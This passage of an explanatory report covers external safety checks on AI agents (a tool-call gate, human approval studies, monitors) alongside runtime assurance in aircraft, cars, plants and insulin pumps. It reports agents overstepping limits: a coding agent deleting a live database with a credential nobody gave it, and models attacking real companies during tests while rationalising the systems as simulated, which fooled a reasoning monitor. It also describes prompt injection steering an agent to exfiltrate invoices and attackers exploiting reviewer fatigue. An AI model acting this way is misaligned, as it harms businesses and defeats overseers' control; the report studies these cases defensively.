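| Nothing, because the rules forbid the action | 153 |

Software can repair a call only when the arguments are at fault. For the 252 rejections of that kind, LeanGuard tried up to 32 edited versions of each call, in order of preference, and returned the first version for which it found a complete proof that the rules permit it. It repaired 88 of the 252 calls, typically in about two milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the repair switched a refund to the original payment method.

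The developers ran the search only on recordings, so its effect on live agents is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them. This suggests that many of the repairs were sensible.

A proof that the rules permit a tool call does not show that the customer wants it. The cancellation tool's only argument is the reservation number, so repairing a rejected call by changing that number would cancel a different booking. LeanGuard's cancellation rule rejected 69 airline calls, and the developers classed none of them as repairable in this way.

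### Failing open and failing closed

If the gate breaks, the airline can either block cancellations until it is fixed (failing closed) or let the model cancel bookings unchecked (failing open). Suppose the gate is down for an hour, during which 200 passengers ask to cancel and 120 of them are entitled to. Failing closed delays all 120. Failing open leaves the other 80 cases to the model alone, and if it wrongly cancels one in ten of them, the airline gives away eight refunds.

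Failing open therefore becomes less risky as models improve, at least when the failure is accidental. It remains dangerous if an attacker can make the check fail on purpose, for example by sending a request that crashes it, because the attacker can then choose when it fails and concentrate on persuading the model.

LeanGuard fails closed, blocking a call whenever a fact it needs is missing or malformed. This caused few problems on τ²-Bench. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped there, 72 were stopped because the connecting software mishandled the precision of prices.

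The gate interfered with ordinary tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the developers gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The completion rate stayed at 75% on the telephone tasks, which rarely require changes.

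Most of this loss came from missing permissions, not broken checks. With the gate, agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they completed without it. In 992 of these, the gate first blocked the agent from registering a patient, so later steps had no patient record to work with. In another 810, it first blocked some other change that nobody had authorised. Only 103 began with the gate failing closed because it could not establish the facts it needed.

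A third option is to ask a person when the check is unsure or broken. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with a language model that sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When a simulated user banned a whole category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that share to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption from 4% to 7%. Most misses remained because the model was confident in its wrong answers.

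A tool can also fail after a call has passed the gate. If the cancellation tool times out, the agent cannot tell whether the booking still exists, and retrying might pay the refund twice. LeanGuard records each permitted call before running it. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the record and does not retry automatically.

### How carefully people review requests

Several of these designs depend on a person to make the final decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

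Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's model judge blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

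Anthropic published these results to support making its judge the default. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and people may be more careful with their own work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention to some kinds of request.

The reviewer's decision also depends on what the request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

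Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens. The last column converts the median decision time into an hourly pace without breaks.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 221 |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 154 |
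| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 93 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 108 |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

These times also limit how many requests an airline's staff can review. At 33 seconds each, 2,000 cancellation requests a day would take more than 18 hours of uninterrupted reading. If a gate settled nine in ten of them, staff could review the rest in less than two hours.

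Reviewing fewer requests may also be safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then tires. The chance of handling the nth request properly is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

When C is 25, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each request after the 25th, until it reaches a floor of 20% at the 65th. In a set of 125 actions chosen to be difficult, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that share to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

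Turan's result follows from an assumed curve that nobody has fitted to data from real people. Anthropic's experiment supports the decline but suggests that even fresh reviewers are far from perfect.

People can reduce the number of approval requests by setting rules in advance, but they may not want to decide that early. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went too far. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of such actions.

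Others stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

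The airline can ask the passenger which booking to cancel, but staff should decide on exceptions, because the passenger would gain from a refund that the rules forbid. The staff screen should show the booking record, the rule that blocked the call and the amount involved.

### A deleted production database

A check cannot stop an action that never passes through it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a login credential, which it tried to fix by deleting some stored data, using another credential it had found in an unrelated file. The live business depended on that data. Rental companies lost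 reservations, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars.

Two external limits were missing. The credential gave access to everything in the company's account, although narrower ones were available. The cloud provider, Railway, kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but it carried out deletion requests sent directly by software at once. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software.

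The model made mistakes too. It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and it deleted data without finding out what depended on it. PocketOS's founder says the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

A narrower credential would have stopped the deletion regardless of the agent's reasoning. The delay would have left time to reverse the deletion, and it also protects against faulty scripts and careless employees. Both limits belong in the service that holds the data, because a check in the agent's harness covers only the routes its developers thought of.

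### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which required the models to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

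The missing limit was isolation from the internet, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on this one layer. The prompts did not say which systems the models could attack, and no monitor was ready to step in during the tests. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the usual safeguards against misuse for hacking.

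Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also erred by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and by pursuing the task recklessly even when it could cause harm.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

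Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have intervened in the three incidents it had studied in depth. Claude Code's judge would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. This miss supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's judge.

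Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, but they still need outside limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Prompts should include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that there is no connection, because the instruction still applies if a connection is open by mistake.

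The airline could make the same mistake by testing its agent on a copy of the booking system that still sends cancellations to the real one. Before each test, engineers should try to reach the real system from the copy and confirm that they can't. They can check the live gate by regularly submitting a forbidden cancellation for a dummy booking. If the booking is cancelled, either calls are now bypassing the gate or the gate no longer enforces the rule.

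## Safety envelopes in aircraft and cars

When a gate rejects a cancellation, the booking stays as it was until somebody deals with it. But a car keeps moving after a check rejects a command from its controller, so the check has to act early enough to prevent a collision and replace the rejected command with a safe one.

### The Simplex architecture

Seto and colleagues named one solution the Simplex architecture in 1998, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues recount in *ASTM F3269*. It has three main parts:

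- The main controller normally drives the car or flies the aircraft. Engineers cannot fully verify it, perhaps because it is a neural network or a human pilot.
- The fallback controller is simpler, and engineers have verified it. It may do nothing except brake.
- The monitor watches the vehicle and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe.

Engineers can then concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. They don't have to repeat it each time they change the main controller, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the design is no excuse for a poor main controller, and that it adds cost and more components that can fail. If a simple controller can do the whole job, engineers should use that.

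### The recoverable set

A vehicle that has not crashed may still be certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The monitor therefore has to know which states the fallback can still rescue. These states form the recoverable set:

R = {x : φ(t, x) is allowed for every t ≥ 0}

Here x is the vehicle's current state, such as its position and speed, and φ(t, x) is its state after the fallback has been in control for t seconds. "Allowed" means the vehicle has not hit anything or broken any other safety limit.

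Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state x′ that the command would produce. The switching condition is:

if x′ is in R, use the main controller's command; otherwise, use the fallback

If the vehicle starts inside R, it never leaves, because the monitor allows only commands that keep it inside and the fallback can always keep it there.

The formula covers all future time, so the fallback must end in a state the vehicle can stay in. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback might end with the aircraft circling clear of terrain and other traffic.

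For a simple vehicle, engineers can calculate R in advance. This becomes impractical when many variables interact, and the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state each time. The simulation is easier to set up, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it runs.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 m/s². Up to 0.5 seconds can pass between the monitor's last check and the moment the brakes take hold. With speed v, delay T and braking rate b, the car needs this much room:

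d = vT + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The monitor must therefore act at least 43.3 metres before the obstacle. If it acts at 40 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

This calculation assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty main controller might accelerate. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could reach 21.5 m/s before the brakes take hold, and it would need 48.9 metres to stop. The monitor should allow for the worst command the main controller could give.

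A wrong assumption about grip does more damage. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. The monitor still switches to the fallback at 43.3 metres, and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Every component has worked as designed, but the safety proof assumed better tyres or a drier road.

Engineers could assume the lower braking rate everywhere, but then the monitor would interrupt drivers on dry roads 33 metres earlier than necessary. They could have the car estimate its grip and adjust the threshold, but safety would then depend on the estimate. Or they could exclude slippery roads from the operational design domain, which works only if the car can detect them and slow down in time.

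### The parts in ASTM F3269-21

The standards body ASTM turned this design into a set of requirements for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, known as F3269-21, divides the work among five parts. The last column applies them to the braking car:

| Part | Its job | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the vehicle in normal use | A neural network that drives |
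| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use it | Compares wheel speed with satellite positioning |
| Safety monitor | Detects danger and chooses who has control | Compares the distance left with 43.3 metres |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects the network or the fallback to the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe | Brakes to a stop |

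The input manager checks each reading's format and range, and whether related readings are consistent over time. These checks matter because a protective function acting on false data can itself cause a crash, as MCAS did.

ASTM distinguishes two limits. The vehicle must never cross the outer one, the "predefined bounds", and crossing it means the whole system has failed. At the inner one, the "trigger threshold", the monitor switches to the recovery function. In the braking example, the obstacle is the outer limit and the inner limit is 43.3 metres before it. The gap must be long enough to allow for every delay, from detecting the problem to completing the recovery.

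Designers must also work out where the protection applies. For each monitor, they find the set of conditions in which it can detect misbehaviour. For each recovery function, they find the set in which it can keep the vehicle safe. The system's coverage is:

coverage = (all monitors' sets combined) ∩ (all recovery functions' sets combined)

Suppose a drone can detect terrain wherever it has a map. It can recover by climbing, which works above 15 m/s, or by parachute, which works above 60 metres. It is unprotected when it flies below 60 metres at 15 m/s or less, or anywhere off the map. The standard forbids relying on the system in those conditions, so the designers have to add a recovery function or prevent the drone from flying in them. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, also want the recovery to suit the hazard. The formula alone doesn't ensure this, because it would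 count a point as protected even if the drone could detect only another aircraft there and avoid only the ground.

A system can also switch too often between the network and the fallback. If the car brakes for a moment, it may drop back inside the threshold, return control to the network, accelerate and have to brake again. ASTM tells designers to prevent this "chattering". Designers can do this by keeping the fallback in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition for release, such as coming to a stop.

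The trusted parts, which are the monitor and the recovery function, need the level of assurance that the main controller's job would normally require. If a mistake in that job could destroy the aircraft, engineers must develop both parts to the strictest standard. Simplex therefore saves effort only if both are much simpler than the main controller.

Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, include this simplicity in their recommendations for NASA. They also want the monitor to be as independent as possible from the system it watches, so that one fault does not disable both. Engineers should verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which it might take over. They should also confirm that their assumed conditions match those in which the aircraft will fly, the step that failed on the slippery road.

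A safe fallback may be to abandon the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project on uncrewed cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach people.

### NASA's formal verification

NASA researchers have proved that the Simplex design works if its parts meet certain conditions. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, wrote the design as a mathematical model and checked the proof with PVS, a program that verifies each logical step. An engineer who wants to use their result has to prove three things about a particular system:

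1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for normal operation holds or the fallback is able to take over.
2. While the main controller is running, the system stays safe between one check and the next. If the monitor's condition has stopped holding by then, the fallback is still able to take over.
3. Whenever the fallback takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

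The second condition is usually the hardest, because it has to hold for anything the main controller might do. In the researchers' braking example, the controller may choose any acceleration up to a maximum. The proof needs no other facts about the controller, which could therefore be a neural network that nobody understands.

Slagel and colleagues discovered from the proof that they needed a limit on the time between checks. If the monitor checks too rarely, the car may go from safe to unrecoverable between checks. In the earlier example, each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres to the distance the car needs. The team later applied the method to several operations by uncrewed aircraft and derived how often their sensors must take readings (Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, 2024).

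The proof is about a model of the vehicle and assumes the braking rate, so PVS would accept it for both the car on the slippery road and the car on the dry one. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the practical difficulties of building such a system.

### Filters that alter a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the main controller's command completely, which can mean a sudden stop for the passengers. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. If u is the command the main controller wants, the filter finds the permitted command u′ that minimises:

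‖u′ − u‖²

This is the squared difference between the two commands. To decide which commands it permits, the filter tracks how much room the vehicle has to spare. For the braking car, ignoring the half-second delay, the spare distance is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

The filter lets h shrink quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. Suppose h may shrink by no more than half its current value per second. The highest acceleration the filter permits is then:

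a = b × (0.5h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with braking of up to 6 m/s², the two designs would respond as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | Does nothing | Limits acceleration to 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Does nothing | Brakes at 2 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Does nothing | Brakes at 5 m/s² or more |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |

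The filter responds more smoothly but much earlier. Engineers can let h shrink faster, which makes the response later and more abrupt. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, the two approaches kept a vehicle within similar limits, though the filters were slightly more conservative.

Filters suit the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a group of small robots. Nobody could check every program in advance, and users want their robots to follow the code as closely as possible. A filter adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

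A filter usually needs more computing power than a switch, and engineers still have to find a recoverable set. If a gust of wind or an error in the model pushes the vehicle outside that set, there may be no permitted command. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a backup controller for such cases.

### Black-Box Simplex

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be very difficult, particularly when many vehicles have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at each step:

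1. The main controller proposes a command, such as accelerating for the next tenth of a second.
2. The fallback controller proposes a complete plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, such as parked at the roadside.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one. Otherwise it keeps the previous plan.
4. The module carries out the next command from the stored plan.

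The system must start with a safe plan. The module then replaces each plan only with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can make mistakes without causing a crash, and if a simulation takes too long, the module continues with the plan it already has.

A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the vehicle would make no progress. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the module always accepts the main controller's commands if the main controller always leaves a way out, the fallback always finds it, and the module always recognises it.

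They tested the design on simulated F-16s spaced around a circle, with a main controller that flew them all straight at the centre. The fallback used neural networks that researchers had developed to help two aircraft avoid each other. The module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet:

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
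|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but forced much wider detours than necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft settled into something like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

The module can only be as reliable as its simulation. In this test, the simulation used the same F-16 model that generated the test flights, which gave its predictions an advantage they would not have in real flight. Leaving only half a foot to spare would be reckless with a real aircraft. Engineers can allow for errors by calculating every position a vehicle might reach, which took about two milliseconds for seven simple robots.

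Speed is another limit. On a laptop, the software simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time. It could then simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, unless it split the work among several processors.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which keeps fighter pilots from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began using it on its F-16s in 2014. The main controller is the pilot, who is trained and licensed but may become disoriented or pass out in a tight turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground has caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

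The system has a single fallback, a manoeuvre that pilots already know. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it began this manoeuvre, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. It takes control when the predicted path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

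The developers had to set the threshold late enough for pilots to accept it. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground.

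They chose 1.5 seconds as the limit based on these flights. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an activation with less than 1.5 seconds remaining does not count as a nuisance. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds, which leaves little room for errors in the map or the prediction.

Hobbs and colleagues list the collision-avoidance system's priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They consider this order, which puts collision prevention last, critical to pilots' acceptance. The system does not activate during landing or in-flight refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a component it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt it, switch it off or choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying. Each of these exceptions prevents some unwanted activations but leaves a situation in which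 the aircraft could still hit the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two similar rescues over Nevada, about six months apart.

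Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier date. Both counts come from the system's developers, but the cases with unconscious pilots are convincing because those pilots could not have pulled up themselves. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. The rescue counts cannot confirm that estimate because they leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

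The work on Auto GCAS also led to the ASTM standard. Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that NASA adapted the system for small drones and added other monitors, such as one that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. US aviation officials saw this as a way to certify autonomous aircraft, and an ASTM group published the first version of the standard in 2017.

More air forces are adopting the original system. The US Navy is about to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week (2026). Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

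## Independent limits in plants, medical devices and markets

An aircraft's fallback system has to keep the plane flying, but many chemical plants can stop safely. If the pressure in a reactor climbs too high, a separate system can close the feed valve regardless of what the main controls are doing. Insulin pumps and stockbrokers' computers have independent limits too, but these are harder to design because a patient can't go without insulin for long and a faulty trading program can do serious damage in seconds.

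### Shutdown systems in process plants

A plant's basic process control system runs it from day to day, reading temperatures and pressures, taking instructions from the operators and adjusting the equipment. The safety instrumented system acts only when a reading passes a set limit. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides it into detectors, a computer that makes the decision, and devices such as valves or brakes that carry it out. The safety system must act every time a reading passes the limit, without shutting the plant down at other times.

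If a shutdown valve closes by itself, the plant loses some production but nobody gets hurt. A valve that has stuck open is more dangerous, and people may not notice because the valve rarely has to close. Engineers look for such hidden faults with regular proof tests. Suppose a valve sticks open once in 100 years on average, and engineers test it every year. When it sticks, six months pass on average before the next test, so the valve is unable to close 0.5% of the time. Testing it every six months would halve that figure.

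IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for how often a safety function may fail:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
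| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The valve that is out of action 0.5% of the time falls in the SIL 2 range. To claim that level, the hardware must also meet the standard's requirements for how many faults it can tolerate and what share of its failures are either safe or detected automatically. Suppose that out of 100 failures of a complex component, 40 are safe, 45 are dangerous but detected, and 15 are dangerous and hidden, so the share is 85%. With no spare component, engineers can claim only SIL 1, however rarely the component fails. If the system can tolerate one fault, they can claim SIL 2.

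The ranges in the table apply to random hardware failures. itemis, a software company, explains that nobody can meaningfully put a probability on a mistake in the specification or the software. For such mistakes, the standard sets requirements for the development process that get stricter at higher levels. If an engineer typed the wrong pressure limit into the shutdown computer, the system could fail every time the plant needed it, even with perfect hardware.

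### One cause that disables both systems

Suppose the pressure in a plant becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the shutdown fails 0.5% of the time. If nothing else stands between high pressure and an accident, the accident rate is:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

That is one accident every 2,000 years. But the multiplication assumes that whatever raised the pressure did not also affect the shutdown. If both systems read the same pressure sensor, for example, and it sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps adding gas and the shutdown system detects no problem. Engineers call this a common cause failure, which Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry* defines as the failure of two or more separate channels because of the same event or events.

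If 2% of the dangerous events also disable the shutdown, the rate becomes:

0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005) = 0.00249 per year

Accidents are now about five times as frequent, or roughly one every 400 years. The shutdown fails about 2.5% of the times the plant needs it, so it performs like a SIL 1 system.

Making the shutdown ten times as reliable would lower the accident rate only to 0.00205, a reduction of 18%. Giving the shutdown its own sensor would reduce the rate by 80% if that removed the shared cause completely. For the same reason, a second model judge adds little when its misses overlap with those of the first.

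Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can show that it has no potential for common cause failures with the other layers. This condition is hard to meet because a power disturbance or a repeated maintenance error can affect several pieces of equipment that look separate on a diagram.

### Adding AI to a plant

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, for example in power stations and water-treatment works.

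The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the system has no standing access to the plant's network. Suppose a company uses a model on an outside server to predict when a generator will need repairs. If the model could log in to the plant to fetch readings, an attacker who took over the server could use the same connection. A one-way link that only carries readings out of the plant removes that route. It also prevents the model from adjusting the generator, so an engineer has to read its recommendation and schedule the work.

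Some AI systems control equipment directly. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit such control unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, operators should choose points at which a person steps in. A reading from a different sensor or a change in the state of the plant could trigger this.

The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, for instance when the AI's output becomes too inaccurate. The guidance gives no figures, so each operator has to choose its own. Operators could also fall back on manual control, but the agencies warn that staff may lose the necessary skills if they rely on AI for too long. A plant that plans to use manual control as a fallback needs to keep training people in it.

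The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can produce plausible but false information. They say plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in the business network, perhaps to analyse exported data.

The guidance is voluntary, and it applies established plant engineering to AI without reporting tests of how well these measures work. The case for sending data only outward is still strong, because it leaves an attacker no inbound connection to use. The advice to involve a person is less certain to help, because people in the approval experiments often let harmful actions through.

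### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a pump. The pump gives a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and can also give a larger single dose, called a bolus.

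Omnipod 5, one such system, has a small pump called a Pod that sticks to the skin. According to Omnipod's technical guide, its algorithm predicts the wearer's glucose an hour ahead and adjusts insulin every five minutes. The guide lists a maximum basal rate, a maximum bolus and an automatic Pod shut-off among the settings that affect delivery, and warns users not to change their settings without guidance from a healthcare provider.

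The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies the pump and the dosing algorithm as separate devices with separate requirements. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, so a corrupted command should not cause the pump to deliver a dose. The pump's instructions must also list the smallest and largest doses it can deliver. These protections would not stop a dose within the pump's range but too large for a particular child, which is one reason for the personal settings.

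The pump and algorithm are separated more in software than in hardware. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025) for a revised Omnipod algorithm describes the pump as "functionally independent" from the algorithm, but the algorithm runs on the Pod itself. One hardware fault could therefore affect both, as with the shared sensor in the plant.

#### When the glucose signal disappears

If the Omnipod algorithm receives no glucose data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics' website. In this mode, the wearer receives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

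Stopping insulin altogether would put a person with type 1 diabetes at risk of ketoacidosis, so the fallback has to be a moderate dose that the person and their doctor have already chosen. Rausand makes a similar point about industrial equipment, which in some situations is safe only while it is being controlled.

A false signal is harder to handle than a missing one. The drug hydroxyurea can cause falsely high readings from the Dexcom sensors that work with Omnipod 5. The algorithm might respond with too much insulin, and the 20-minute rule would not help because readings would still be arriving. The maker advises people who take the drug not to use the system with a Dexcom sensor. It also warns against using the algorithm for pregnant women, critically ill patients and people on dialysis, because nobody has evaluated its safety in these groups. These exclusions work like the limits of an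 operating domain, but they depend on patients and doctors to follow them.

#### What the regulator requires

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the requirements for the dosing algorithm. In general, the algorithm may take readings only from glucose sensors that the FDA has cleared for this use, and may send commands only to cleared pumps. The maker must also:

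- provide clinical data from the kinds of people who will use it;
- trace every identified hazard to a control, and show that each control works in the finished device;
- test what happens when devices lose contact and when they reconnect;
- record commands, alarms, faults and lost connections, so that investigators can find the cause of a wrong dose.

In the study for the original Omnipod 5 clearance, 240 people aged 6 to 70 used the system. Children spent 15.6 percentage points more of their time in the target glucose range than they had on their usual treatment, and older participants spent 9.3 points more. There were three cases of severe low glucose, none attributed to the system, and one case of ketoacidosis, which probably began with a fault where the insulin enters the body. The study compared people with their own earlier results, not with a separate group, so some of the improvement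 may have come from the extra attention they received. The results are good evidence that the whole system helps, but 240 people are too few to show how the limits perform in rare emergencies.

Later changes also need evidence. The maker needed a new clearance to let users choose a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, below the previous minimum of 110. It supported the change with a simulated trial, in which performance at 100 was no worse, within an agreed margin, than real-world performance at 110. A simulation is cheaper than a trial in people and puts nobody at risk, but it depends on an accurate model of how people respond to insulin.

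### Limits on orders in financial markets

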